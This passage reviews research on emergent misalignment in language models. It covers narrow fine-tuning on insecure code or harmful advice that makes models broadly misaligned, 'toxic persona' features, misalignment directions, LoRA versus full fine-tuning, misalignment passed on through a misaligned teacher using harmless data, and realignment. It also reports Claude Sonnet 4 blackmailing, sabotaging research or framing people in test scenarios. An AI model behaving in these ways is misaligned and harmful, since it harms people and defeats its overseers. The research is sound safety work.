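Wang and colleagues looked for such a direction in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained it on text like that used in pretraining, which gave 2.1 million features, and picked out the 1,000 whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad advice. They then added each feature's direction to the model's internal state to see what it did.

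Ten features had a strong effect on misalignment. Adding the strongest one, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The written reasoning of some RL-trained reasoning models also included references to a "bad boy persona".

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that, besides the rise in bad features, other features became less active, and that strengthening some of them again realigned the models. Weakening many of these features in the original model did little to misalign it, so losing them is probably not enough to cause the effect by itself.

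Emergent misalignment must involve more than a loss of safety training that uncovers an unsafe pretrained model, since it also occurs in a model that never had safety training. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned such a version of GPT-4o on bad advice. It had scored 7% for misalignment beforehand, because of a few narrow problems, and became broadly misaligned afterwards, much as the ordinary version did.

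Drake and Eberstadt found that all their instruction-tuned models drifted back towards the pretrained model by a similar amount, whether they were trained on secure or insecure code. They also calculated a misalignment direction, the average difference between a model's internal states on misaligned and aligned answers. Only LoRA training on insecure code clearly moved models towards this direction. However, on a separate set of texts, even these models moved slightly away from it, though less than the fully fine-tuned models did.

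They also tested whether the direction causes misaligned answers. When it was added to models that shared only pretraining with the model it came from, 2.8% of answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for a random direction. In the model trained on medical advice, removing that model's own direction lowered the rate from 21.4% to 9.8%, while removing a random one made no difference. About half the misalignment remained, so this direction can't fully explain it.

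### Whether there is one general trait

Soligo, Turner and colleagues found that models trained on different harmful datasets developed very similar misalignment directions, with cosines mostly above 0.8. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that this similarity depended on the choice of datasets, which were all requests for advice. In the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3.1, the medical-advice direction had a cosine of 0.77 with the financial-advice direction but −0.04 with the insecure-code direction. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned.

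Drake and Eberstadt also found that each dataset produced a largely separate direction in Qwen. After they corrected for the model's activations varying much more in some directions than others, the cosine between the finance and sports directions fell from 0.57 to 0.04, and the largest cosine was 0.27, between code and medical advice. The two studies disagree about which datasets are most alike, partly because they measured similarity differently, but neither supports the idea that a single mechanism controls misalignment.

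Li and colleagues also reject the idea that the model takes on an evil persona. They compared fine-tuned models with a model instructed to be evil. The fine-tuned models behaved worst on prompts that resembled their training data, while the instructed model showed no such pattern. This is good evidence against a complete change of character, but it doesn't rule out a bad trait that some prompts bring out more than others.

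### When full fine-tuning spread less

Drake and Eberstadt found that fine-tuning on insecure code changed behaviour more widely when it changed less of the model. Over four further pairs of runs, LoRA produced 3.4% misaligned answers and full fine-tuning 0.3%. The pretrained version of Qwen showed the same contrast, with 1.8% for LoRA and 0.06% for full fine-tuning, so the effect doesn't depend on earlier instruction tuning.

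Within LoRA, a higher rank also meant less misalignment:

| LoRA rank | Misaligned, all answers | Misaligned, prose answers only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% |

The last column matters because models fine-tuned on code often answered ordinary questions with code, which the test didn't count as misaligned. Among prose answers, the misalignment rate falls less as rank increases, but the fall is still clear. Full fine-tuning led to even more answers in code, so its low rate may be partly because it produced fewer prose answers. In the full fine-tuning run with the most prose answers, 7 of 429 (1.6%) were misaligned. Misalignment therefore spread much less than with low-rank LoRA, but it may still have spread slightly.

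Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank update may have too little capacity to learn the specialised task of writing insecure code separately. Strengthening an existing misaligned trait takes less capacity and also makes such code more likely, but the trait then affects the rest of the model's behaviour. Full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn the code task separately.

Several of their tests support part of this account. Before training, pushing the model's internal state towards the misalignment direction lowered the loss on insecure code, while a random direction had almost no effect. After full fine-tuning, the misalignment direction had little effect on the loss. In another test, they removed that direction from the internal state throughout LoRA training and restored it afterwards. The resulting model gave misaligned responses in 2.0% of its prose answers, compared with 5.1%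 when they removed a random direction.

They also ruled out the length of the update as the reason. A penalty that kept the fully fine-tuned weights close to their starting values left misalignment at about 1% or less, even when the penalty was strong enough to stop the model from learning to write insecure code.

The training losses fit the explanation less well. When Drake and Eberstadt used the same training program for both methods, full fine-tuning ended with a higher loss (0.20 to 0.22) than LoRA (0.16 to 0.17). If full fine-tuning avoids the general trait because it can learn the task better, it should fit the training data at least as well as LoRA. Weak training can't be the whole reason for its low misalignment either, because full fine-tuning still produced little misalignment at a lower learning rate, where its loss matched LoRA's.

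Training on harmful medical advice also caused wider misalignment under both methods, with 25.1% misaligned answers after LoRA and 22.1% after full fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that harmful advice is already close to general misalignment, so even a model with plenty of capacity becomes generally misaligned when trained on it. They admit that their direct measure of this closeness is weak.

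Subtracting a fixed amount of the misalignment direction from the medical model's internal state during full fine-tuning was meant to keep the model away from that direction, but misaligned answers rose from about 19% to 28%. A plausible reason is that training adjusted the weights to cancel the subtraction, and the adjustment remained when the subtraction stopped. The insecure-code experiment had removed the direction altogether, which leaves nothing to cancel, so the different results may come from the type of intervention as much as from the data.

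The contrast between LoRA and full fine-tuning may not hold for other models. Training on insecure code with LoRA produced at most about 2% misalignment at every rank in Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion weights, and one of the five LoRA runs on the 32-billion-weight model showed no effect. A single comparison on the code-specialised Qwen model gave the same pattern as the main experiments. GPT-4o became misaligned after training on insecure code, but OpenAI hasn't said whether that fine-tuning changed all its weights.

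### Which situations the behaviour reaches

Askin and colleagues measured how far bad behaviour spreads across topics and tasks. They built 12 datasets by combining three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, criticising and summarising). They trained a separate LoRA update on bad answers from each dataset and tested every resulting model on all 12.

Misalignment spread more readily to a new topic than to a new task. Bad tutoring about medicine, for example, carried over more to tutoring on other subjects than to other medical tasks. Advice and tutoring also affected each other strongly, perhaps because both can involve telling the user what to do.

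The same pattern appeared in a small GPT-2 model trained on an artificial language in which every task had two possible answers. Askin and colleagues labelled one answer aligned and the other misaligned, though neither was harmful. They first trained the model to give the aligned answer everywhere, then trained it to give the misaligned answer for one combination of task and topic. The model began giving misaligned answers elsewhere too, especially on similar tasks. A new way of answering can therefore spread to other settings even when the model has no concept of malice.

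Li and colleagues' results on data format are consistent with this. They rewrote harmful medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. On average, the code versions caused about half as much misalignment as the advice versions. The test questions were ordinary conversation, so the advice format was closer to them. Some of the difference between medical advice and insecure code in Drake and Eberstadt's experiments may therefore come from the data format.

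Before any fine-tuning, Li and colleagues also predicted where misalignment would appear. They compared the original model's internal state on each of 822 test prompts with its average state on the training prompts. The closer the two were, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. They averaged scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and chose the layer that gave the best correlation. Both choices probably make the relationship look stronger.

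Distance could also be a proxy for how open-ended a prompt is. A request for life advice, for example, has many more possible bad answers than a request to translate a sentence. Open-ended prompts tended to be closer to the training data for the three advice datasets, but not for insecure code. Askin and colleagues found more misalignment on prompts that left more room for a coherent bad answer. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment*, found that a model's activations before fine-tuning could predict its later alignment scores. Several lines of evidence therefore suggest that the spread of misalignment follows the structure of the original model.

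A model can become misaligned from harmless training data if a misaligned model guides the training. Askin and colleagues used harmless prompts to train a student model with a misaligned teacher, both of which started from the same aligned model. In one version, the student wrote all the answers and the teacher supplied only the probability it would have given each token. The student still became misaligned, more so than when it learned from answers the teacher had written. Changing the data changed how much misalignment the student acquired, but the teacher determined which tasks and topics the misalignment affected most.

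### Realignment

Emergent misalignment is usually easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and eliminated the misalignment by fine-tuning it on about 200 good answers. Askin and colleagues found that good answers from almost any of their 12 datasets brought misalignment close to zero, whichever dataset had caused it.

As in the relearning tests for hidden abilities, if a model gives good advice again after training on unrelated material, such as summaries, this suggests that it never lost the ability. In this sense, the change was shallow, even though it affected the model's answers on many subjects.

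A model that recovers quickly may still have the harmful tendency. If a small amount of training can switch the model from bad answers to good ones without rebuilding either ability, another small amount may switch it back. Low misalignment after realignment doesn't show how much further training it would take to change the model's behaviour again.

### Whether good behaviour spreads too

Safety training is meant to make good behaviour generalise from limited examples to every situation. Boyi Wei and colleagues found in 2024 that the weights most critical to safety in Llama 2 chat models made up about 3% of the total. Ordinary fine-tuning after safety training can weaken safe behaviour.

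Anthropic has published evidence for and against the idea that alignment training carries over widely. In May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues reported that some training carried over to very different situations. In December, Lindsey wrote for the company's interpretability team that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

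The May experiments contain examples of both. The table gives Claude Sonnet 4's average misbehaviour across three tests after training on different datasets. In these tests, the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar situations, in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
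| Similar situations, with better ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Ten thousand examples of good behaviour in nearly the same situations helped only a little. The advice dataset worked much better. This seems to be more because of the quality of its explanations than because its situations differed from the tests. When Kutasov and colleagues left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the document that sets out how it should behave, misbehaviour was 19%.

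The effects of training on documents also generalised. Training on many texts about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. On a smaller Claude model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later RL. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Anthropic similarly reports that teaching models the content of such a document improves how they generalise from later alignment training.

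The two statements may be compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues were looking for methods that generalise well and describe the best they found, while Lindsey describes what often happens. The project began after Claude 4's safety training failed to generalise. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations without tools, and it had not prevented misbehaviour when the model acted as an agent. Just adding descriptions of tools that the model never needed made later safety training work better on the tests.

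The two statements may also concern different outcomes, since a model can avoid blackmail in several tests without having the same character everywhere. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Models trained on the constitution also answered questions about what Claude believes differently from questions about what "you" believe, and this was still true of Claude Opus 4.5. A model can therefore behave well in unfamiliar situations while its good behaviour still depends on whether it treats itself as Claude.

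Work on emergent misalignment suggests a possible common cause. Training favours whatever change most easily lowers the loss. A model trained on thousands of similar dilemmas might learn to behave well in them by recognising that type of scenario, which would help little elsewhere. If it is trained on explanations of why actions are right across many different problems, strengthening a general trait may be an easier way to reproduce them. Zhang and colleagues tried different learning schedules on narrow harmful data and found no convincing evidence of a run that fitted the data equally well but stayed better aligned. This fits the idea that the general change was easier to learn, although full fine-tuning on insecure code shows that a narrow solution sometimes exists.

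Researchers could test this explanation on safety training with the method Drake and Eberstadt used for insecure code. Before fine-tuning, they would strengthen a general good trait in the model and measure how much the loss falls on each dataset. If the explanation is right, fine-tuning on the datasets with the largest drops should produce the behaviour that generalises most widely.
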